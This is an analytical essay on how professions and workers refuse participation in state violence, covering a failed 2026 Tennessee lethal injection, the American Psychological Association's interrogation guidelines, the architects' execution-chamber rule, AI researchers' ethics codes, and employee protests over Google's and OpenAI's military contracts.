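On September 30, 2026, Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike, who had murdered 19-year-old Colleen Slemmer in 1995, when Pike was 18. A federal appeals court stopped the execution an hour before it was due, but the Supreme Court let it proceed later that day. Staff gave Pike a dose of pentobarbital, but she stayed awake and raised her head to ask officials whether her arm was supposed to feel that way. They gave her a second dose, as the protocol required. Nearly half an hour later, witnesses could still hear her snoring behind a closed curtain. The protocol did not say what to do next, and an ambulance took her to hospital.

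Pike regained consciousness. Her lawyers believe the drug collected in her arms and did not enter her bloodstream (Miller, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, 2026). In October they reported that she had pneumonia and a blood clot in one arm. By December 1 she was back in prison, where her lawyers said officials were holding her in isolation (PBS News, *Christa Pike's attorneys say she is being kept in isolation*, 2026).

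Maher called the case unparalleled in the Associated Press' *Failed Tennessee execution renews the debate over death penalty methods* (2026). She said seven other prisoners had survived because staff could not get into a vein, but nobody had previously survived the drugs themselves. Reiland and Hale report in *Christa Pike transported to hospital following two failed lethal injection attempts* that it was also Tennessee's second unsuccessful lethal injection within months.

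It is hard to say how much the refusals contributed to the problem. Drug makers' restrictions had made the old three-drug method difficult to maintain, and Tennessee switched to pentobarbital alone in 2024. But if Pike's lawyers are right, the problem was the placement of the intravenous lines. The prison department said its staff had followed every step of the protocol, and if that is true, the protocol was inadequate.

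### Did the difficulties help abolition?

Lain, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that this trouble has done more for abolition than anything since the exonerations of death row prisoners around 2000. Opponents of the death penalty used to fear lethal injection because it made executions look like putting a pet to sleep, and so made them easy to ignore. In Lain's account, it now has the opposite effect, in three ways.

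First, it has kept executions in the news. Lain lists a major national story for every year from 2014 to 2024, including Oklahoma's use of the wrong drug and Ohio's pause in executions. Second, it has given people reasons to distrust the officials in charge. Arizona hired a nurse whose licence had been suspended, and Maryland used an executioner whom the local police had fired and who had faced charges of poisoning neighbourhood dogs. Third, it has brought in allies who may not object to the death penalty itself. Drug companies sue to protect their contracts, and press associations sue over secrecy.

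The argument is plausible, and if it is right, the refusals achieved more by making executions difficult and embarrassing than by preventing them. But Lain also writes that lethal injection has brought the death penalty "to its knees", which is hard to reconcile with 47 executions in 2025. A list of news stories is evidence that people heard about the problems, but it doesn't show that they changed their minds.

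Polls are a more direct test. Gallup found in October 2026 that 49% of American adults favoured the death penalty for convicted murderers and 45% opposed it. *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first reading below 50% since 1971. The poll is weak evidence that the attempt to execute Pike, the day before polling began, changed opinion. Support had been 52% a year earlier, and Gallup called the two results "statistically similar", according to Political Wire's *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (2026). Support had peaked at 80% in 1994 and was already down to about 64% in 2010, when the shortage began, so around half of the decline happened before most of the events on Lain's list.

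Pew Research Center polls found the opposite trend, with support for the death penalty for murder rising from 60% in April 2021 to 66% in July 2026. Differences in how the two organisations conduct their polls might explain why Pew's figure is higher, but not why it rose during years of bad publicity. The July 2026 poll came before the attempt to execute Pike, so it cannot show whether that attempt changed public opinion.

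National averages may not matter much, because a few states carry out most executions and their governors answer to their own voters. In Gallup's poll, 73% of Republicans still supported the death penalty, compared with 28% of Democrats. Tennessee's Republican governor, Bill Lee, did respond to the failed execution by postponing the state's one remaining execution of the year and ordering a review. Seven weeks later, Texas executed Reinaldo Dennes, who was 70, after staff had struggled to find a vein. His spiritual adviser said that Dennes thrashed about and begged them to kill him. Florida had carried out its 20th execution of the year about two hours earlier.

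## What happened when psychologists and architects changed their codes?

The American Medical Association ruled on lethal injection before any state had used it. The American Psychological Association, by contrast, told psychologists in 2005 that they could help the military question detainees, and did not forbid this until 2015, when no interrogations were taking place at Guantánamo Bay. The American Institute of Architects refused at least twice to prohibit the design of execution chambers before doing so in 2020. The psychologists' case is closer to military AI, because the Pentagon helped write the rules meant to restrain it.

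### Psychologists and interrogation after 2001

After September 11, 2001, both the CIA and the military used psychologists in interrogations. Two of them, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, helped run the CIA's "enhanced interrogation" programme as contractors. Many people now regard that programme as torture. At Guantánamo, the American naval base in Cuba, military psychologists studied detainees and advised interrogators.

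Psychologists also gave the government a legal defence. The Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy* explains that secret Justice Department opinions declared the CIA programme lawful partly because health professionals were monitoring it for safety. A general refusal by the health professions would have weakened that argument, whether or not it changed the interrogations.

The association's ethics code offered little guidance. In 2002 a military psychologist asked whether it covered advice to interrogators who were trying to "break down" a suspect, and the head of the committee revising the code replied that such detail was beyond the code's scope. The revised code also let psychologists obey a law or order that they could not reconcile with an ethical duty. Critics later called this a "Nuremberg defense". The committee had proposed the change in October 2000, mainly to protect psychologists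 who received court orders for patients' records, but the change also left a loophole for psychologists who advised interrogators.

In November 2004 the *New York Times* reported that the Red Cross had found psychologists at Guantánamo involved in coercion "tantamount to torture". The American Psychological Association set up a task force in response.

### How the Pentagon helped to write the 2005 guidelines

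Much of what is known about the task force comes from Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*. The association hired these lawyers after a journalist's book alleged that it had colluded with the government. They interviewed 148 people and had access to the association's emails.

The association's staff first suggested a fairly balanced task force. The board then asked for nominations and received 111, about 70% of them psychologists outside the military and government. The day before the selection committee met, it received a letter from Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo. She named five of the six defence psychologists the committee later chose. Those six outnumbered the three other voting members. Dunivin's husband, Russ Newman, ran the association's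 most influential department and took part in the task force's meeting, and nobody disclosed the conflict of interest.

Stephen Behnke, the association's ethics director, drafted the report in close consultation with Morgan Banks, a senior Army psychologist on the panel. Its central test, that interrogations should be "safe, legal, ethical and effective", came from a military policy that Banks and Dunivin were already drafting. An earlier version would have banned psychologists, with a large exception, from helping with techniques that deliberately caused psychological distress. Banks replaced that passage by hand with wording that contained no such ban.

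The report did forbid any part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. But the Bush administration had defined torture very narrowly, and the defence psychologists would not agree that sleep deprivation or stress positions always counted as abuse. Ten years later, Banks told the investigators that holding a detainee in a push-up position might be acceptable. The board declared an emergency and adopted the report by email within a week. The association's president explained that psychology was "getting pretty well trashed in the media".

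Hoffman and colleagues concluded that association officials had colluded with the Department of Defense to keep the ethics rules no stricter than the military's own. They found no proof that these officials knew abuse was continuing, but considerable evidence that they had avoided finding out. The main motive was to please the department, which employed many psychologists, paid for research and had trained some psychologists to prescribe drugs. The department was also deciding which profession would advise its interrogators.

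In June 2006 the department announced that it would seek this advice from psychologists rather than psychiatrists, according to Psychiatric News' *Military Looks to Psychologists For Advice on Interrogations*. A senior official said that the psychologists' "clear support" had influenced the decision. The American Psychiatric Association had been less accommodating, and its members largely lost the role. One profession's refusal gave another an opportunity, which is defection on a larger scale than a single doctor or pharmacist agreeing to help with an execution.

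The cooperation continued for years. Behnke regularly cleared the association's public statements with Banks and told him that "discretion about prior review is essential". From 2006, without telling the association's board, he also taught ethics on the military's course for interrogation advisers. The fees were $1,250 to $5,000 a class, and most of the money seems to have gone to the association.

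### Is the Hoffman report accurate?

Four psychologists named in the report published a long rebuttal. The Society for Military Psychology, a division of the association, had its own task force prepare a response, according to the society's *Hoffman Report*. Banks, Dunivin and Larry James, another Army psychologist on the 2005 panel, sued Hoffman, his law firm and the association for defamation in 2017. A trial judge dismissed the case under a District of Columbia law that allows early dismissal of suits aimed at speech on public issues.

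The appeal has been mostly about that law. In *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025), the full District of Columbia Court of Appeals upheld it and sent the psychologists' other objections back to a smaller panel. The decision did not consider whether the report was accurate. By June 2026 Hoffman's side was asking for a rehearing, with support from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) and TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, so the panel had presumably ruled against Hoffman's side on at least some points.

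Emails written at the time support the report's account of who chose the panel, where the wording came from and who approved the public statements. Its findings about motives are easier to dispute because they are matters of judgement, as is the lawyers' use of the word "collusion" for a secret effort to match the Pentagon's preferences. The lawyers also had limited access to military documents and witnesses. The defence psychologists maintained that their presence made interrogations safer because they could stop interrogators from slipping into abuse. Even if they believed this, government employees had helped to write the ethical rules for their own work without the public's knowledge.

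### The 2015 ban and the Pentagon's response

The association's members had voted against this kind of work in 2008, though Times Higher Education reported doubts at the time that the vote would stop it. In August 2015, a month after the Hoffman report became public, the association voted overwhelmingly to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. The new rules also barred them from treating detainees at places the United Nations considered in breach of human rights law, including Guantánamo. Psychologists could still treat the troops there.

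General John Kelly, whose command oversaw Guantánamo, responded in December by withdrawing psychologists from work with detainees. Many states use the association's code in licensing, and a spokeswoman said that Kelly would "not jeopardize them losing their credentials". As with North Carolina's executions in 2007, the code had an effect because a licensing board might enforce it.

Kelly's order changed little, however. Guantánamo had six psychologists at a time and 107 detainees. The military said it no longer interrogated detainees and only held interviews they had requested. Psychologists stopped observing these interviews. Although abusive interrogations had inspired the rule, its most visible effect was on the detainees' mental health care, which psychiatrists, nurses and medical corpsmen took over.

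In a January 2016 letter, Brad Carson, a senior Pentagon official, asked the association to reconsider its "blanket prohibition", Roll Call reported in *Pentagon Wants Psychologists to End Ban on Interrogation Role* (2016). He was most concerned about the ban on treating detainees, according to an association email quoted by the Miami Herald. The ABA Journal's *Defense Department wants group to lift ban on psychologists' participation in interrogations* adds that he warned of harm to recruitment and asked the association to confirm that the ban was "a matter of policy, not an ethical mandate". That distinction could affect a psychologist's licence, because a state board that has adopted the ethics code has not necessarily adopted all of the association's policies.

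Despite what Physicians for Human Rights called sustained pressure, the American Psychological Association voted in August 2018 to keep its ban on military psychologists treating detainees at Guantánamo. The group welcomed the decision in *American Psychological Association Maintains Ban on Psychologists at Guantánamo*.

The Pentagon then wrote its own rules that kept psychologists in interrogations. The Department of Defense's *Behavioral Science Support (BSS) for Detainee Operations and Intelligence Interrogations* (2019) allows only licensed clinical psychologists with doctorates, and technicians they supervise, to provide this support. They may observe interrogations and advise on them. The work is voluntary, and the department may not punish anyone who declines it. The department also may not use these psychologists as safety officers, although safety had been the main public argument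 for their presence in 2005.

The Department of the Army's *Behavioral Science Support for Detainee Operations and Intelligence Interrogations* (2023) addresses the ban more directly, stating that military professionals need not join any professional organisation or follow its policies. Yet it uses the association's ethics code as its basis and describes the aim as "safe, legal, ethical, and effective" operations. In effect, the Army has kept the association's general principles but set aside its specific prohibition.

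### Who paid a price?

The association does not seem to have disciplined any psychologist for taking part in the interrogations. When someone complained about Mitchell in 2005, staff found three members with that name and did not check whether any was the CIA's contractor. One was, and he resigned his membership nine months later while the complaint was still pending. The ethics office closed a complaint against James after reading only the documents the complainant had sent.

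The association kept a case against John Leso, who had advised interrogators at Guantánamo, at the preliminary stage for six years. A state licensing board also declined to act against him. An official who recommended that the association close the case wrote that sleep deprivation and withholding food might not be abusive, depending on their duration and intensity. Meanwhile, the association was publicly describing its rules as strict.

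The Hoffman report led to the departure of four of the association's top officials, who were dismissed, resigned or retired early, according to OUPblog. These officials had managed the policy, while the psychologists who had worked in interrogations kept their standing with the association.

### The architects' rule on execution chambers

Raphael Sperry, president of Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility, began campaigning against prison design in 2003. About nine years later, his group petitioned the American Institute of Architects to forbid members from designing execution chambers and cells for prolonged solitary confinement. The institute's code already said that members "should uphold human rights in all their professional endeavors". Sperry thought this covered such buildings, but Helene Combs Dreiling, a former president of the institute, saw the code as being about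 how architects practise, treat one another and serve their clients (Lazaro, 2016).

The institute rejected the proposal. In *AIA Responds* (2015), the campaigners at Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility called its reply "full of legalisms". The institute rejected a similar request in 2019, concluding that designing an execution chamber was not necessarily unethical, but reversed itself a year later. Under the new rule, quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Ethical Design Advocate Raphael Sperry on Why the American Institute of Architects*, members "shall not knowingly design spaces intended for execution". A second rule covers spaces intended for torture, including indefinite or prolonged solitary confinement.

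The political climate had changed between 2019 and 2020, though the arguments were much the same. Protests over police killings of Black Americans spread across the country in the summer of 2020. That December, Architectural Record published the institute's press release, which presented the rules as part of an effort to address structural racism.

It is hard to tell whether the rules have changed any building. Membership is voluntary, as Human Rights Watch's *US Architects Join Movement Against Capital Punishment, Torture* (2020) points out, so a prison department can hire a non-member. It may not need an architect at all to convert an existing room. The words "knowingly" and "intended" also limit what the rules cover, because a prison can build an ordinary cell and later use it for solitary confinement. Any effect is more likely on large prison projects, where established firms compete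 for the work and have reputations to protect.

### Should reformers stay and design better prisons?

Some architects argued, much as some doctors do about executions, that refusing would leave the work to people who cared less. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) describes this argument and the campaigners' reply that a less harmful prison still helps keep an unjust system going. Sharlyn Grace, a lawyer and organiser in Illinois, says in the article that abolition requires people to "shrink the system now", before they can end it.

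Good design can reduce some harms. An architect could have fixed the dim lighting that Judge Fogel criticised in California's execution chamber, for example. Design can do less about prolonged solitary confinement, where the harm comes mainly from the isolation, though a larger window might help a little. The institute's rules roughly follow this division. They forbid members to design spaces whose purpose is to harm, but leave them free to improve the rest of the prison.

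Prospect also describes a version of this choice in AI. Chelsea Barabas, then a doctoral student at MIT, was on a team trying to improve the algorithms that recommend whether to release defendants before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that even a better algorithm would support an unjust practice. Her team instead built a tool that estimated the risk of a judge unlawfully depriving someone of liberty. Few clients would pay for such a tool, but it shows that people can refuse a task without leaving the field.

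### State influence and late rules

The psychologists' case suggests that a state has more influence over a professional body when it employs or funds many of the members. Prison departments had little to offer the American Medical Association, because executions provide very little paid work for doctors. The Pentagon, by contrast, was one of the country's largest employers of psychologists. Yet financial dependence cannot be the whole explanation, because the psychologists' association resisted the same employer after 2015. Secrecy seems to have mattered about as much as money, since by then members knew what had happened in 2005 and officials would have found it much harder to repeat a quiet arrangement.

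Both bodies also acted late. The CIA's programme was winding down in 2005, and President Obama ended the harsh interrogation programmes in 2009, six years before the psychologists' ban. American executions had peaked 21 years before the architects' rule. A profession may find it easier to condemn a practice once fewer of its members depend on it, but the American Medical Association's early rule on lethal injection shows that professions do not always wait.

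A rule cannot have caused a decline that came before it. It could still matter if the practice returns, as executions did in 2025. The Army has already told psychologists that they need not follow the association's policies, so for them the rule's effect would depend largely on the licensing boards.

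## What do AI researchers' codes say, and who can enforce them?

The ethics codes of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE, an engineering society, apply to members who work on AI. Neither code mentions weapons or forbids military work. The harshest penalty for a breach is expulsion, and an expelled member can still write software. Many AI researchers object strongly to some military uses, and in 2018 a group of them won a concession from a Korean university by threatening to boycott it.

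### What the codes require

The ACM updated its code in 2018, for the first time since 1992, and does not seem to have revised it since. The ACM (2018) tells members to avoid harm, which it defines as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". When a system is meant to cause harm, the people responsible must make sure the harm is "ethically justified" and keep it to a minimum. An engineer who believes a war is just could meet that standard, and so could one who thinks better targeting will kill fewer bystanders. The American Medical Association (AMA) leaves much less to the individual, because it forbids a doctor to choose an injection site for an execution, whatever the doctor thinks of the death sentence.

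The IEEE code commits members "to hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", but does not specify whether the public includes people in an enemy country. Members also promise to avoid injuring others by "false or malicious actions, rumors or any other verbal or physical abuses", which reads like a rule about how to treat colleagues. They must also avoid unlawful conduct, but most weapons work is lawful.

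The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society for AI researchers, adapted the ACM's code in January 2019 and still had that version on its website in 2026. The AAAI copied the rule on harm almost word for word but changed the one on privacy. The ACM tells members to use personal information only for "legitimate ends and without violating the rights of individuals and groups", whereas the AAAI tells them to use it "in accordance with the applicable laws and regulations". The AAAI code also calls for informed consent and respect for human rights, so a lawful act can still breach it. But a researcher asked to help with a lawful surveillance programme would find its privacy rule easier to satisfy than the ACM's.

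Computer scientists were arguing about weapons before the ACM revised its code in 2018. In December 2015 Moshe Vardi, the editor of Communications of the ACM, wrote that the concept of autonomy was vague and that it was hard to establish what had caused a death on the battlefield. A reader replied in a letter to the magazine that the ACM's code already contained the answer. The 2018 revision did not add a sentence about weapons, though one could have settled the matter.

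ACM has come closest to a ruling in its *Case Study* of an invented defence contractor, Q Industries. Q sells bomb-disposal robots and crowd-monitoring drones. After protesters damage some of the machines, Q adds facial recognition and then automated tear gas and pepper spray. Several governments secretly ask for lethal responses, including shooting known individuals, and Q agrees. Some engineers resign and prepare to speak out, and Q sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements.

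The ACM concludes that Q violated the code, mostly because of the risks to protesters and bystanders. Q had put their free speech and privacy at risk, and even its non-lethal weapons might hurt or kill them without due process. The ACM does not conclude that automated lethal weapons are always wrong, so a system that fired only at enemy tanks might well comply with the code.

The ACM considers the engineers right to speak out, even in breach of their agreements, but it also calls Q's lawsuit "justified" and expects them to accept the consequences. The IEEE offers engineers somewhat more. Under its bylaws (IEEE, 2022), it may support those whose livelihoods are at risk because they followed its code, and may even submit arguments to a court on the ethical issues. It does not have to do either, and its ethics committee must first investigate and report to the board.

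### What a breach costs

Complaints against ACM members should normally be filed within 180 days, a short time for military projects that may stay secret for years. The chair of the ethics committee can decline to pursue a complaint. Under the ACM enforcement procedures in force in 2022, penalties range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. If the member contests the case, three quarters of the entire council must vote for a penalty, unless the member accepts a hearing before a panel of three. The IEEE allows five years for complaints, counted from discovery if nobody could reasonably have discovered the conduct sooner. Its penalties are a reprimand, loss of a senior grade, suspension and expulsion, and each requires two-thirds votes of both a hearing board and the directors.

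Neither the ACM nor the IEEE seems to punish members often. Don Gotterbarn, who led the ACM's revision, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that the association had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code, but that "it didn't happen a lot". IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) announced that the IEEE had suspended a member for five years for breaking what appears to be the clause on harassment. There appears to be no public case of either body disciplining a member over military work, and it is hard to see what the charge would be as the codes are worded.

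The ACM had nearly 100,000 members in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*, but nobody has to join it to build AI, so a member it expelled could keep working. Anaesthesiologists faced a more serious threat from their certifying board.

Academic researchers are more exposed to sanctions, because the ACM can bar people from its conferences and journals, and a university career depends on publishing. Conferences can also reject papers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) notes that NeurIPS, one of the two leading AI conferences in the study, rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 after ethics advisers had reviewed them. But a conference has no leverage over an engineer at a defence contractor who doesn't need to publish.

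### What medicine has and AI lacks

By 2019, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, and many of these principles were similar to those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) doubted that they would work as well in AI as in medicine, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks. The table lists these alongside what happened when the medical profession tried to keep its members out of executions.

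| What medicine has | What AI development has | What happened with executions |
|---|---|---|
| A common aim, and legal duties to patients | Duties mainly to employers and shareholders | Doctors disagreed about what they owed a condemned prisoner |
| A long history and a shared professional culture | People from many fields, with no agreed idea of a good developer | The AMA had a rule from 1980, but few doctors knew of it |
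| Tested ways of turning principles into practice | Broad terms such as "fairness", which developers interpret for themselves | The AMA listed forbidden and permitted acts |
| Licences, medical boards and malpractice law | Expulsion from a society that nobody has to join | One board's threat worked until a court overruled it |

The most important difference between weapons work and medicine may be that an engineer has no patient. A doctor who refuses to give a lethal injection can point to a duty to the prisoner, though Carlo Musso, the Georgia doctor, thought the same duty was a reason to help. An engineer has no such relationship with the people a weapon will hit and may feel more responsible for the soldiers it protects.

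Mittelstadt adds that large teams build AI systems and that a harmful result is hard to trace to one member's decision. Some developers never learn what their work is for. A doctor who inserts an intravenous line for an execution knows what it is for, whereas David Danks could only suppose that intelligence agencies were using his brain-mapping algorithm.

Medicine's lead on accountability is smaller than the comparison suggests, since no American doctor seems to have lost a licence for helping with an execution. That record fits well with a review of earlier research that Mittelstadt also cites, which found that a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations make it part of their culture and enforce it.

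### Does reading the code change decisions?

Few American doctors in the 2001 survey had heard of any guidelines on executions, so a code might work better if people read it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and explained what they would do. The researchers told some of them to consider the ACM's code when deciding, and compared their answers with a control group's.

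Emerson Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018) that having an up-to-date code was admirable, but that his team had been "unable to find any effect" of the code on developers' decisions.

People may act differently than they did in the experiment when their own job is at stake, and a study with 168 participants could miss a small effect. The participants also only read the code; no employer required them to follow it, and they faced no penalty for ignoring it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a code that a licensing board enforces, but it is a fair test of the ACM's code as most developers would come across it.

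More encouragingly, participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software research. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics.

### Licences and oaths

If the trouble is that nobody enforces the codes, one answer is to license AI developers in the way that states license doctors. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, make this case. They begin with a developer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. The developer can complain, but managers may ignore the complaint or threaten to find someone else. Society would be better off if every developer refused such work, yet each one who refuses alone pays too high a price.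 They call this a social dilemma and propose to remove it roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI must hold a licence.
2. National organisations keep a register of developers and, with their members, write the code.
3. A developer who behaves unethically can lose the licence.
4. An employer then gains little by replacing a developer who refuses, because the code binds the replacement too.

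Strümke and colleagues discuss several objections. There is no agreed definition of an AI developer, so a company could claim that its staff are something else. Many people who build AI already belong to another profession, and some belong to none. Rival organisations might publish conflicting codes, or large technology companies might sponsor a code to influence it. Strümke and colleagues reply that these conditions need to change, or ethical AI development will fail. They also concede that professional codes may have less effect than they believe.

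Strümke and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that another member of a profession would do what its code forbids after a colleague refuses. Missouri's anaesthesiologists did refuse to help with executions, but other states found doctors, nurses and paramedics who would. States also issue professional licences, so a government that wanted autonomous weapons could pass a safe-harbour law to protect engineers who worked on them.

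The proposal may not cover weapons. It takes its risk categories from the European Union's 2021 draft AI law, which excluded systems built exclusively for military purposes. A licensing scheme with the same exclusion would cover developers of hiring tools but not developers of purely military targeting systems.

Mittelstadt suggests starting with a smaller group, such as people who build facial recognition for the police. That group would be easier to define, and its work would include at least one coercive use of AI by the state. But proposals to license computing professionals are old, and few places have adopted them. Mittelstadt also warns that codes for individuals distract from the companies that employ them, whose business decisions limit what any developer can do.

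An oath would be much easier to introduce. Strümke and colleagues describe a proposal by Abbas and colleagues for a Hippocratic oath for technologists, who would promise to understand the ethical implications of technology, tell the truth and act responsibly. They would sign in public and receive a digital badge for their online profiles. The main aim is to raise awareness, which an oath might do. But someone could sincerely promise to act responsibly and then build a more accurate weapon, and the oath would not protect an employee who refused to build one.

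### What researchers believe

A code is easier to enforce if most of the profession already agrees with it. Zhang's team surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the other leading conference, about military uses of AI. The team emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent considered two of three military uses, chosen at random, and rated their support for other researchers working on them from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

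| Military use | Strongly opposed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

Researchers clearly distinguished between these uses and on average slightly favoured work on logistics. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Aiken, Kagan and Page, who likewise found that AI professionals in the United States objected more to battlefield uses than to others.

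Researchers working in the United States also trusted the American military less than the public did to shape AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, their average trust was 0.73, compared with 1.56 for the public in a 2018 survey.

If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of the researchers said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These answers probably overstate what would happen, because threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and saying in a survey that one would threaten to is easier still. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, so fewer of them would face the choice. Still, losing even a tenth of its best researchers over a contract would matter to a company.

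The survey is seven years old. It predates both Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which may have made some researchers more willing to work on defence, and the widespread use of large language models. Opinion could have moved in either direction since.

Taken at face value, the results suggest that AI researchers might support a professional rule against lethal autonomous weapons but would be much less likely to support one against surveillance work. The survey had no question about software that recommends targets for a person to approve, though such software makes up much of current military AI.

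### The 2018 pledge and the KAIST boycott

Some researchers made commitments without waiting for their professional bodies to act. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 individuals and 160 organisations had signed when the institute announced it, including Google DeepMind, its three founders and Elon Musk.

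Several signatories have since moved closer to the military. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies, including Google, which owns DeepMind, and Musk's xAI. That February, Google had revised its AI Principles to remove a promise not to build AI for weapons. These moves don't necessarily break the pledge, which covers lethal autonomous weapons but not other military AI. However, nobody is responsible for checking compliance, and a signatory who broke the pledge would risk only embarrassment.

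AI researchers penalised KAIST, a leading South Korean science university, by boycotting it. In February 2018 KAIST opened a centre for military AI research with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, responded with an open letter signed by more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries. They said they would not visit KAIST, receive its visitors or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

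The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost at once, and the researchers called off the boycott within a week of announcing it. Shin said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons, so the boycott may not have prevented anything. But it got a public commitment from a named institution, something neither the ACM nor the IEEE seems to have obtained on this subject.

KAIST was unusually easy to pressure. It had announced the centre publicly, it relied on foreign colleagues for collaboration and prestige, and it could satisfy them without closing the centre. A boycott by professors would have hurt Hanwha much less.

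## What have AI workers changed by refusing military work?

In 2018 Google's employees pushed the company into giving up a Pentagon project and promising not to build AI for weapons. Google withdrew that promise in 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, although about a thousand employees had signed a letter objecting to this. The 2018 protests clearly changed what Google did for several years, but it is much less clear that they limited the Pentagon, because other companies took on the work.

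### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The software marked objects in the footage, such as vehicles and people, for an analyst to check. Google supplied some of the AI and called the work non-offensive. But identifying a vehicle can be the first step towards bombing it, and *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, Fortune, 2026) describes the footage analysis as part of the military's targeting work.

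Google's role in Maven became public in March 2018. In April, 3,000 employees signed an open letter opposing it (Belfield 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). The total later reached roughly 4,000 (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*), and several people resigned. The signatories wanted Google to cancel Maven and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology.

Google partly met each demand. In June it announced that it would not renew the Maven contract, though it could still finish the work it had agreed to do. It also published its AI Principles, including a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes the two most relevant promises, which were not to build weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" or surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms".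 Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

That October, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Google may therefore have given up a contract it was unlikely to win.

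The Pentagon still found suppliers after both decisions. Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the military, took over much of Maven. Microsoft won JEDI in 2019, and after the Pentagon cancelled that contract, Google was one of four companies to share its replacement. Belfield points out that Google depends on ordinary consumers, so it has to care what the public thinks, whereas Palantir relies on a few large clients. The employees' refusal therefore moved much of Maven to a company less vulnerable to public pressure.

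### Where workers' power comes from

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote soon after these events and traced the AI community's successes to two sources.

One source of AI workers' influence was their bargaining power, which depends on how much each side would lose if they failed to agree. A company that lost its researchers would struggle to replace them, while the researchers could easily find other jobs. AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year at the time, and estimates of the number of specialists worldwide ranged from 22,400 to 300,000. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said in a 2019 remark quoted by Belfield that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there are too few of them.

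The other source of influence was shared expertise. Political scientists use the term epistemic community for a network of experts who share beliefs about their subject and whom policymakers treat as authorities on it. Nuclear scientists and strategists formed such a community before the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. AI researchers had similar standing on autonomous weapons and helped get the subject discussed at the United Nations, but they did not secure a ban. Shared expertise probably gives them more influence over governments and the press than over an employer, which already has plenty of experts.

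Belfield also treats employees as a possible veto player, a group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. On this view, the Pentagon and Google's managers thought in 2018 that they were the only parties to the deal, but found that they also needed the employees' agreement.

The theory fits Maven well, but Maven was an easy case because the contract was small by Google's standards and the government did not penalize the company for turning it down. Belfield warned that the supply of talent might catch up with demand and that a larger community might agree on less. He also noted that few tech workers were in unions and that non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking out, even after they had left. In August 2018, during a dispute over a censored search engine for China, two employees wrote that "employees organizing against the latest dubious project cannot be our only safeguard".

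### Google withdraws its pledges

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. It also said that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

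Hassabis later told staff that the principles "haven't changed", according to Turner, who was then a research scientist at DeepMind. The test is now apparently whether "the benefits substantially outweigh the harms". Turner replies that a company commits to a principle in advance so that it cannot talk itself out of it later. Google could also have served democratic governments while refusing particular uses.

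Both objections seem right to me as a reading of the text, but the older promises were weaker than they looked, because they bound only Google and could be deleted by the people who wrote them.

### The campaign against a Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 the Pentagon told its AI contractors to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused in February, and employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse too. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same week. After protests from staff and customers, and at least one senior resignation, its chief executive apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

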